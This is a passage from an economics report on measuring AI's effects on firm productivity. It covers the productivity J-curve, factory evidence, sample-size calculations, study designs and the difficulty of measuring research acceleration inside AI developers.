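A researcher with accurate records and a good comparison group can still get the wrong answer by stopping too early or studying too few firms. Stopping early matters most if measured performance follows a J-curve, falling after AI adoption and later rising above its starting level.

### Why productivity may fall first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how accounting can produce this pattern. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train staff, prepare data and reorganise work. Accountants record a new server as an investment, but they usually treat the weeks that staff spend learning to use it as an ordinary cost. The books then show the same people producing less, although part of their work is an investment. When that investment pays off, the books show extra output with no extra input to explain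 it.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce €100,000 a year. Ten of them spend year 1 preparing an AI system instead of doing their normal work, and five do so in year 2. From year 3 the system adds €0.5 million a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff preparing the system | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded output (€ million) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
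| Productivity compared with year 0 | | −10% | −5% | +5% | +5% | +5% |

A researcher whose data stop after year 2 would find an average loss of 7.5%. Data for all five years after adoption would give an average of zero, because the firm gives up €1.5 million and then gains €1.5 million. A researcher who first observes the firm in year 2 and returns in year 5 would find a gain of 10.5%.

For productivity growth, the model gives the size of the error in any year:

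true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per euro of recorded investment × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth rate of investment − growth rate of the stock it builds)

If each recorded euro of investment comes with nine hidden ones and recorded investment is 1% of output, measured growth is too low by 0.9 percentage points (9 × 0.01 × 0.10) when investment grows by 30% and the stock by 20%. Measured growth is too high when investment grows more slowly than the stock, and the error disappears when the two grow at the same rate. That is why research spending, which American firms have built up steadily for decades, shows almost no J-curve, while software shows a large one. In the 2021 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure after adjusting for computer hardware and software.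 The 2018 draft put the gap at 22%, so the correction depends a good deal on the details of the method.

### Losses and recovery at American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and a co-author, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of a J-curve inside firms. It uses a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories in 2021, and a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms with records for 2012 and 2017 and growth figures up to 2021. The AI covered includes machine vision, speech recognition and AI-enabled robots. About 23% of factories used some AI in 2021. The estimates below are for one standard deviation more AI use.

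| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in 2021, with controls | productivity | −1.3% |
| Factories in 2021, with an instrument | productivity | −44% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | productivity | −1.9% |
| The same firms in 2017 and 2021 | sales per worker | +0.3% |
| The same firms in 2017 and 2021 | employment | +0.8% |

The controls in the first row are unusually rich and include management practices and other digital technology. McElheran and colleagues argue that any remaining selection should make AI look better than it is, since well-run factories adopt more of it, so a negative estimate is hard to dismiss. But in their data, factories that were less productive in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021. Part of the 1.3% loss may therefore predate AI adoption.

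The instrument identifies factories whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. These factories used more AI, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, and were about 6% less productive. The instrumental-variable estimate divides the productivity difference by 0.08, which multiplies any link between the instrument and productivity other than through AI use by about 12. Such a link is plausible, because managers may notice that they lack AI experts only after looking seriously into AI, and those managers may run the better factories.

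To check whether the instrument affected productivity directly, the economists looked at workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single factory, two groups in which the instrument did not predict AI use. A direct effect should appear in these groups too. The economists found no significant link, but the margins of error run from about −8% to +4% for the workshops and from −7% to +4% for the single-factory firms, so a direct effect of −6% is still possible.

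In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues called their findings "causal evidence" and reported a loss of about 60 points. By December they reported a loss of 44%, probably the same coefficient properly converted from logarithms, and wrote that they did not aim for "definitive" causal estimates. Their comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 is more believable because it removes every fixed difference between firms and assumes only that hardly any used AI in 2012. However, a firm that was already declining could still have turned to AI.

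The recovery is much smaller than the loss. Sales per worker grew 0.3% more over the four years after 2017, which is less than a fifth of the 1.9% fall before it. This comparison is rough because the earlier measure also adjusts for capital. The data show a fall followed by faster growth, but not yet the rise above the starting level that defines a J-curve. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived until 2021, and the economists accept that some upward selection bias probably remains.

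The regression for 2012 to 2017 implies that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI and older ones lost. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less. After 2017, the headline gain for young businesses is about 2% faster growth in sales per worker, but the estimated gain shrinks with age. The 2% applies to a firm about one year old, and the estimate falls to 0.3% at 25 years, the average age in the sample.

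McElheran and colleagues find that factories at least 25 years old dropped good habits when they brought in AI, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and attribute about half of these factories' productivity loss to this. They also find that AI led factories to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. All of these results rely on the doubtful instrument, but they describe a different J-curve from the one in the accounting model. A factory that loses output because its production line keeps stopping is not building an asset of the same value, and it may never earn the loss back.

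### What carries over to generative AI

The factory data end before generative AI was widely used. A camera system that checks parts for defects needs training images, changes to the production line and perhaps a backup line. A chatbot that drafts letters needs almost none of this, so the size and duration of the factories' losses are not a good guide to what happens when an office buys chatbot subscriptions.

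Heavier uses of AI, at least, still require firms to reorganise work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms through 300 million records of software work, including code changes and calendar entries. Coding assistants and AI agents both made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully reach the firms' software output or employment. With agents, colleagues took longer to review each piece of code and sent more of it back for revision. The shortfall could be the bottom of a J-curve, if firms later find a quicker way to check code, or a lasting limit on what agents add.

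### How many firms a study needs

Two groups of firms will differ by chance even if AI does nothing. The typical size of the chance difference is the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ firms per group)

The standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between firms. Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it. They therefore plan for an effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of a significant result. Rearranging gives the number of firms:

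firms per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. If productivity growth over three years has a standard deviation of 0.4, or roughly 40%, a study comparing adopters with non-adopters would need 12,800 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level (2 × (2.8 × 0.4 ÷ 0.014)² = 12,800).

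This calculation assumes that every firm in one group uses AI and no firm in the other does. If a researcher offers AI to a random half of the firms, and the offer raises adoption by 30 percentage points, the average gain among firms offered AI is 0.3 × 1.4%, or 0.42%. The required sample size rises by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.3)², about 11, to roughly 142,000 firms per group. The Census Bureau's AI supplement received about 117,000 replies in total.

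Solving the formula for the effect size gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size is likely to distinguish from zero.

| Firms per group | Smallest effect, full adoption gap | Smallest effect, 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 12,800 | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% |

A study needs half as many firms if it can use records of industry and past results that explain half of the variation in growth. Adding comparison firms helps less. The German data for 2018 include 409 adopters. With that many, the smallest detectable effect at this standard deviation would be 5.5%, even with an unlimited comparison group.

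Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 1,000 firms in each group, an estimate has to reach about 3.5% to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4%, about one study in eight will reach that threshold by chance, and their estimates will be at least two and a half times the true effect. Journals that prefer significant results would publish mostly these overestimates.

Estimates of AI's effects become less precise as the time since adoption grows, because only the earliest adopters have used AI for long enough to contribute. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) shows this with simulated firms whose true effects are known. Its method correctly finds a small loss in the year of adoption, with a standard error of 0.3 points. Five years later, only one group of adopters remains and the standard error is 1.3 points. Restoring the original precision would take about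 19 times as many firms. The two-year estimate for heavy AI spenders among Ramp's customers has the same weakness. A J-curve, in which losses come before gains, makes the problem worse because the gains come in the years with the least precise estimates.

### What a null result rules out

Finding no significant effect is different from ruling out effects above 1%, because a non-significant result may mean only that the study was small. With a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, an estimate of zero is compatible with anything from a 3.5% loss to a 3.5% gain. With a standard error of 0.25 points, the same estimate would rule out effects larger than about 0.5% in either direction.

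Rice and Guerrini compare 1,296 listed companies that adopted AI with similar companies that did not. They describe growth in revenue per employee as flat on average, with an estimate of −0.2 points a year and a margin of error from −1.0 to +0.7. The gain that executives expect, about 0.5 points a year, is inside that range. Gains above 0.7 points a year are therefore unlikely at these companies, but the estimate is consistent with both the executives' forecast and zero gain. The Danish study of chatbots reported which effects on pay and hours it could rule out, and more studies should do the same.

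A narrow margin of error applies only to the period studied. If AI follows a J-curve, a large study that ends in year 2 will rule out gains up to that point but miss the later ones.

### The tools change during the study

A firm that adopted AI in 2023 probably bought a chatbot that answered questions, while one that adopted it in 2026 may have bought agents that complete a day's programming without help. Both count as adopters of the same technology. Chen and Stratton avoid this problem by treating assistants and agents as separate technologies with separate adoption dates, but few datasets allow this.

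How companies use AI also changes over time. In Rice and Guerrini's data for 2015, about 80% of companies reporting AI used it only in what they sold to customers. By the end of 2025, the most common answer, at 46%, was that they used it both in their products and in their own operations.

A study that runs from 2023 to 2026 averages the effects of quite different tools, while a six-month study may describe a tool that its users have replaced by the time the results appear. McElheran and colleagues were still presenting their 2021 survey at a conference in July 2026.

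Better tools can also look like a J-curve. The invented figures below show the effect on productivity, in percentage points, under two explanations.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-curve, firm adopts in 2023 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| J-curve, firm adopts in 2025 | | | −1 | −1 |
| Better tools, firm adopts in 2023 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Better tools, firm adopts in 2025 | | | +1 | +3 |

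Among firms that adopted AI in 2023, a J-curve, in which productivity dips after adoption and later rises, looks much the same as the effect of improving tools, especially in a small study. The two explanations predict different results for firms that adopted in 2025, because a J-curve depends on the time since adoption, whereas better tools help every user as soon as they become available.

Rice and Guerrini found that before ChatGPT's release, revenue per employee grew 1.4 points a year more slowly at adopters than at matched companies. Afterwards it grew 1.6 points faster, though that estimate is only marginally significant. They interpret the change as the bottom of a J-curve followed by the start of its rise. But they divided the data by calendar date, so the later period includes companies that had only just adopted AI. On their interpretation, those companies should still have been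 in the dip. Better tools explain the change at least as well. ChatGPT Enterprise customers that had signed up at different times also increased their use together in early 2026, which supports that explanation.

### When the J-curve becomes an excuse

If a fall in productivity is read as the start of a J-curve, and no change as its turning point, then no result can count against AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the "bottom of the J-curve" and argues that firms still lack the complementary investments, such as better ways of specifying and checking code. That may be right, but the bottom can be identified only after productivity has risen.

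*The Innovation Tax* studies banks whose filings mention generative AI. Their return on assets was already falling relative to that of comparison banks before the first mention, then jumped by 0.4 percentage points in the quarter of the first mention. The paper attributes the decline to spending on preparation, but it could equally be an ordinary bad spell. Either way, the banks fail the usual check for parallel trends.

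Carollo and colleagues judge that the recent increase in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, so the increase is not clear evidence that AI raises productivity either.

The theory makes testable predictions. Losses should be concentrated at firms that spend heavily on training and reorganisation, and the same firms should gain most later. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions and changes nothing else should have no dip, so hidden investment cannot explain a failure of its productivity to rise. Retraining also cannot explain such a failure at a firm that has spent the same amount on it every year for a decade, because the measurement error disappears when investment is steady.

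Share prices can also help test for a J-curve. In American data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with two to three dollars of stock-market value, compared with about one dollar for ordinary recorded assets. They take the excess as a sign of hidden assets, and suggest using the same method to judge whether a new technology requires such assets. If investors valued adopters' AI spending at no more than its cost, that would be evidence against a J-curve. A higher valuation would be weaker evidence for one, because investors can be too optimistic about AI.

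The most direct prediction is that productivity will eventually rise far enough above its starting level to make up for the earlier loss. Researchers can test this only if they set a date in advance. For example, they could state in 2026 that firms which finished reorganising in 2025 should be more productive than comparable non-adopters by 2028, and that the prediction fails if the confidence interval for the difference is entirely below the gain needed to make up for the loss.

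## What tracking frontier AI in firms would require

To test in 2028 whether AI has benefited firms, researchers will need to start collecting suitable data well before then. Collecting such data is harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, than for the camera systems and chatbots in most existing studies.

### What is different about frontier AI

AI tools and the people who use them change within months. OpenAI released Codex, which lets people delegate coding and other work to AI agents, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of individual users who are not developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. A study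 that recorded only whether a firm used Codex would have covered mostly programmers at the start of that period and a more mixed group at the end.

Agents also need little human time. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week, so staff hours are now a poor measure of the effort behind a piece of work. Leaving out what a firm pays for agents, like leaving out payments to contractors, would make its staff look more productive than they are, so a study needs data on AI spending as well as payroll.

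AI use is very uneven. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both figures are at the list prices outside customers pay. Ramp's customers differ from one another at least as much. If 1% of firms are heavy users, a random sample of 10,000 firms contains about 100 of them. With the spread of productivity growth assumed earlier, a study with 100 adopters could not reliably detect an effect below about 11%, however many comparison firms it had.

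Finally, AI developers work with new models before other firms can buy them. The effects of the newest models therefore appear first inside a handful of companies, and outside researchers depend on what those companies choose to publish.

### Requirements

Each requirement below answers a failure in existing studies.

| Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A vendor's records cover only its own customers | a sample from a business register that includes firms without AI |
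| A yes-or-no question puts light and heavy users together | adoption recorded by application, amount of use and model version |
| Online profiles and executives' estimates can be wrong | outcomes from payroll and tax records |
| Adopters were often growing faster already | at least two years of outcomes before adoption |
| Firms may buy AI because they are about to expand | access in a random or planned order |
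| Losses may come before gains | follow-up over several years |
| Adopters may take sales from rivals | outcomes for competitors too |
| Results depend on researchers' choices, and journals prefer significant ones | an analysis plan written in advance, and publication of null results |

A simple random sample would miss most heavy users. A statistical office could instead survey every firm that vendors identify as a heavy user and a random one in 20 of the other firms, then give each firm sampled from the second group a weight of 20.

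Castellacci suggests recording four things about each AI application: whether it is new to the firm or new to its market, whether the firm built or bought it, what type of AI it uses, and what the firm wants from it. Large organisations can do this, as the US government does with its inventory of AI in federal agencies, which lists 3,611 applications. But a private company would not fill in such a list every few weeks, so a realistic survey would ask once a year about the three or four most important applications. Vendors' logs could supply dates, amounts and model versions.

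Usage logs need checking too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours, and the sample contained 0.1% of the users who let OpenAI train on their requests. Researchers could check the model's estimates by timing people on some of the same tasks.

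A three-year study of frontier AI covers several models, so it would need to record when each firm started using each one. Those dates help separate gains from better models from a J-curve, in which productivity dips after adoption and then rises as firms adapt.

Giving offices access to AI in a planned order is the practical alternative to assigning access by lottery. A company that introduces agents office by office, as each office's old software contract expires, creates a reasonable comparison group as long as the expiry dates are unrelated to how much each office would gain. Starting with the most enthusiastic managers does not create a reasonable comparison group.

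The analysis plan should name the main outcome, the rule for who counts as an adopter, the comparison group and the end date. If AI has no effect, a team that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level should expect one false positive. A plan stops the team from presenting the false positive as its main finding.

### A worked design

In this invented study, a statistical office picks 200 similar towns and invites all 24,000 firms there with 10 to 249 employees. Half of them agree to let the office link their payroll and tax records to vendors' usage logs. The office already holds the payroll and tax records for 2024 to 2026, so the study starts with three years of earlier data.

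A lottery splits the 200 towns into an early group and a late group of 100 each. In January 2027, a random half of the participating firms in the early towns get subsidised access to frontier models. The other half wait until 2030. In the late towns, half the participants get access in 2030 and the rest in 2033.

Suppose that 30% of participating firms use frontier AI with or without the subsidy, 30% use it only with the subsidy, and 40% never use it. Without AI, sales over three years would grow 11% in the first group and 6% in the other two. AI adds 8 percentage points to sales growth at every firm that uses it, and the extra competition reduces growth by 0.4 points at every firm in the early towns.

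| Participating firms, 2027 to 2029 | Number | Use frontier AI | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early towns, offered access | 3,000 | 60% | 11.9% |
| Early towns, waiting | 3,000 | 30% | 9.5% |
| Late towns, waiting | 6,000 | 30% | 9.9% |

An ordinary survey in the late towns might find that 80% of firms use some kind of AI, including 50% that use it lightly and gain nothing. Firms that report using AI grow 10.9% and the rest grow 6%, a gap of 4.9 points. The vendors' logs separate frontier users from light ones. Frontier users grow 19% and everyone else grows 6%, so the gap becomes 13 points, which is further from the true effect of 8 points than the survey's estimate was. Counting light users as adopters had masked part of the selection bias. Better records of adoption can therefore make an estimate worse if nothing else about the study improves.

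The records from before 2027 may help. If the frontier users had also grown 5 points faster over the previous three years, the researchers could subtract that from 13 and get 8. But if those firms grew like everyone else until 2026 and then raised money to expand, the earlier data would show no difference and the estimate would stay at 13.

The lottery solves this because the firms offered access and the firms still waiting contain the same mix of companies. The two groups differ by 2.4 points in sales growth and 30 percentage points in use of frontier AI, so the estimated effect is 2.4 ÷ 0.30 = 8 points, which is correct. If sales growth varies between firms by about 40% and the earlier records explain half of that variation, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 3 to 13 points.

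Tax records also show the sales of rivals, including the 12,000 firms that refused to take part. The firms offered access are a quarter of all firms in the early towns, so if firms are of equal size, their extra 2.4 points should raise average growth there by 0.6 points. The records would show a difference of only 0.2 points between early and late towns, because every firm in the early towns lost 0.4, which means two thirds of the extra sales came from competitors. But the margin of error on the 0.2 would be at least 0.7 points either way, so the study could show that AI helped its users without showing how much their rivals lost.

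Following firms until 2029 covers the period in which a J-curve might turn upward. The second round, in the late towns, shows whether new users in 2030 also fall behind at first, as a J-curve predicts. Either round would detect only a large dip.

The office can compare firms that refused with those that agreed by size, industry and past growth, but it does not know whether firms refused because they dislike AI. Logs also miss employees' personal accounts. If 10% of the waiting firms use frontier AI only through such accounts, the true gap in use is 20 points instead of 30, and the true effect is 2.4 ÷ 0.20, or 12 points, instead of 8. The waiting firms may also buy AI themselves. If use reached 70% among firms offered access and 50% among the waiting firms, the margin of error would grow by half.

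The largest gap is that the lottery cannot measure gains at the firms most eager to use AI, because they would use it with or without the subsidy. These firms probably include most of the heavy users, and researchers still have to study them by comparing results before and after adoption.

### What official statistics could supply

American statistical agencies already hold many of the necessary records. The US Census Bureau has a business register, surveys of AI use and, through agreements with the states, unemployment-insurance records that show who works for whom. Linking the survey answers to the job records is one of eleven recommendations that Goldschlag made in June 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. It may be the most useful of them for firm-level research, because the Bureau's two-weekly AI survey contacts a business at most five times, while the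 job records cover it for years before and after. Even one survey answer would therefore be valuable. The survey would also have to ask when the firm started using AI, since a firm that says yes in its first reply may have adopted it at any earlier date.

Goldschlag also wants the Census Bureau to repeat its detailed AI questions every year, since its first two AI supplements were almost two years apart. Goldschlag recommends adding questions about AI to the government's monthly survey of hiring and layoffs, perhaps including how many hires and layoffs resulted from AI. Goldschlag expects answers about AI's effects to become less reliable the longer a firm has used it, because managers will find it harder to separate those effects from the effects of everything else they changed.

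In the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, the Census Bureau is set to ask firms how much they spend on AI. Dollar amounts separate light from heavy users much better than yes-or-no answers, although they have the same gaps as other spending records. However, by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only the 2023 wave, and at that pace the 2025 answers will not appear before the second half of 2027.

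The White House's AI Action Plan and two bills in Congress propose an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate this work, but the hub was still a proposal in June 2026. It could get agencies to use the same definition of AI and negotiate with vendors once for all of them. It would not produce a new comparison group by itself.

The main gap in Goldschlag's list is that none of its eleven recommendations would vary firms' access to AI at random. They would improve the records of adoption and outcomes but would not reduce selection bias. A government that subsidises AI for small firms and receives more applications than it can fund could remedy this cheaply by choosing recipients by lottery and following all applicants through tax records.

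Academic economists have moved faster than the agencies in some respects. In January 2025 the American Economic Association (AEA) brought together 40 economists, statisticians and people from industry. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (AEA, 2025) reports that participants expected that all businesses might soon say they "use AI", which would make a yes-or-no question useless. A yes-or-no question about the internet would have had the same problem at the end of 2000, when 89% of US businesses with at least 100 employees used it for basics such as email but only 13% used it for more advanced purposes such as online sales. The session's chairs, Karen Dynan and Erik Brynjolfsson, now lead a project on measuring AI at NBER, the US economics research network. NBER held a conference on the subject in May 2026, and its funders included Microsoft, which sells AI to many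 of the firms studied in such research.

### Cost, burden, confidentiality and control

A randomised study is expensive. In the worked design, 1,800 of the firms offered access would use it. If they average 20 employees and the subsidy is $50 per employee a month, three years would cost about $65 million, before spending on staff and data. A government that plans to subsidise AI across the economy could afford that to find out whether it should. But the heaviest users spend far more than $50 a month, and a subsidy that matched their use would cost many times more, so an affordable trial mostly tests moderate use.

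The burden on firms is easier to reduce, because payroll, tax and usage records already exist and the firm only has to agree to link them. But that agreement is difficult to get. Participants in the AEA session reported that researchers can spend a long time negotiating with a company only for it to withdraw at the end. Directors usually make the decision, and they worry about protecting the firm's identity, data security and intellectual property, and about findings that seem to contradict its financial reports. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI are more likely to refuse, published studies will understate job losses.

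One proposal from the session is a secure research centre that would hold firms' data and give approved researchers access to it. More than one team could then study the same company, which would answer the complaint that nobody can rerun the Ramp and ChatGPT Enterprise analyses. Participants expected the centre to be hard to fund. It would not need the text of messages, since counts, dates, model versions and broad types of task are enough for most purposes.

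Confidentiality rules also limit what an agency can publish. The state-level tables from the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey omit about 28% of figures because they could reveal information about individual businesses. Tables about heavy users of frontier AI would have even more gaps, because these firms are rare and often well known. Researchers could still analyse the underlying records in the government's secure data centres.

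Vendors' control of their logs is a harder problem. Goldschlag points out that a private company can stop publishing statistics whenever doing so is no longer profitable. It could also stop after seeing a result that might hurt sales. Goldschlag proposes that vendors agree to give statistical agencies information about their business customers. The agencies would match these customers to the register, as they have already done with patent holders. If a vendor signed the agreement before any results existed, and the agency held the data, the vendor could not withdraw later. Every large vendor would also have to take part, since customers of a missing one would look like non-users.

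### AI developers as firms

AI developers would be the most informative firms to study because they use frontier AI sooner and more heavily than anyone else. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and the median researcher there generated over 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to Johnston and colleagues.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These increases are good evidence that agents became more useful to researchers, but they do not measure how much more research OpenAI produces.

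Researchers choose what to delegate, so agents' success rate can change even if the agents do not. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If a tenth of all tasks had moved from this type of coding to monitoring, the overall success rate would have risen by 5.4 points with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they assign. Still, more than two fifths of all tasks would have had to move in this way to produce the whole 23-point rise in the success rate, so the agents almost certainly improved too. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, in which case the rise would understate the improvement.

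Grading introduces further uncertainty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar analysis in September, in which an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a classifier excluded 30 of every 100 tasks and found that 46% of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A looser standard of success can also make agents look more capable than they are. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that an agent from early 2025 passed the automated tests on 38% of its coding tasks, but none of the solutions that people reviewed was ready to use. Today's agents are far better, but passing a test still doesn't guarantee that the work is usable.

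Even a perfect success rate would not show how much of the research process the tasks make up. If the tasks took 20% of researchers' time and researchers spent all the time saved on equally useful work, output would rise by at most 25%, and by less if they had to wait for computing power. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. It also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had grown too.

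Measures of effort are easily mistaken for measures of output. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, based on how long agents ran. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of "research output", but an agent that runs all night and fails adds to the effort figure without producing any output. Spending is also an unreliable measure of output. The median researcher's daily use rose 62% between September and October, partly because of factors such as a shift to more expensive models.

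The remaining problem is that OpenAI has no comparison group, because nearly all its researchers use agents. It came close to creating one in August 2026, when it restricted work with its Astra models for security reasons. In the training workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59% in a week, but the allocation to its other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Comparing researchers on the two groups of models would therefore exaggerate the harm from the restrictions, because the comparison group gained most of the computing power that the other group lost.

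A developer could get a better estimate by randomly choosing which teams get a new internal model first, while keeping each team's computing power fixed. Suppose 30 of 60 teams get it six weeks early, and reviewers who don't know which teams those are then judge everyone's results. The difference between the two groups would measure the effect of the new model over the old one, but not the effect of having agents at all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends randomised comparisons of work with and without AI, but acknowledges that these take much more effort than other measures.

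Measures that are easier to collect include records of how researchers divide their time, how the company allocates computing power, and how its research spending splits between capital and staff. These would show how far AI is replacing people in research, but not how much faster the research goes. OpenAI's survey of its own staff is weaker evidence because it asked about a hypothetical choice. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents.

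Chan and colleagues also propose that developers report some of these figures confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. This would protect commercial secrets, and governments could collect the same measures from every developer. But with only a few developers, industry totals would hide the differences between them that researchers need to estimate an effect.
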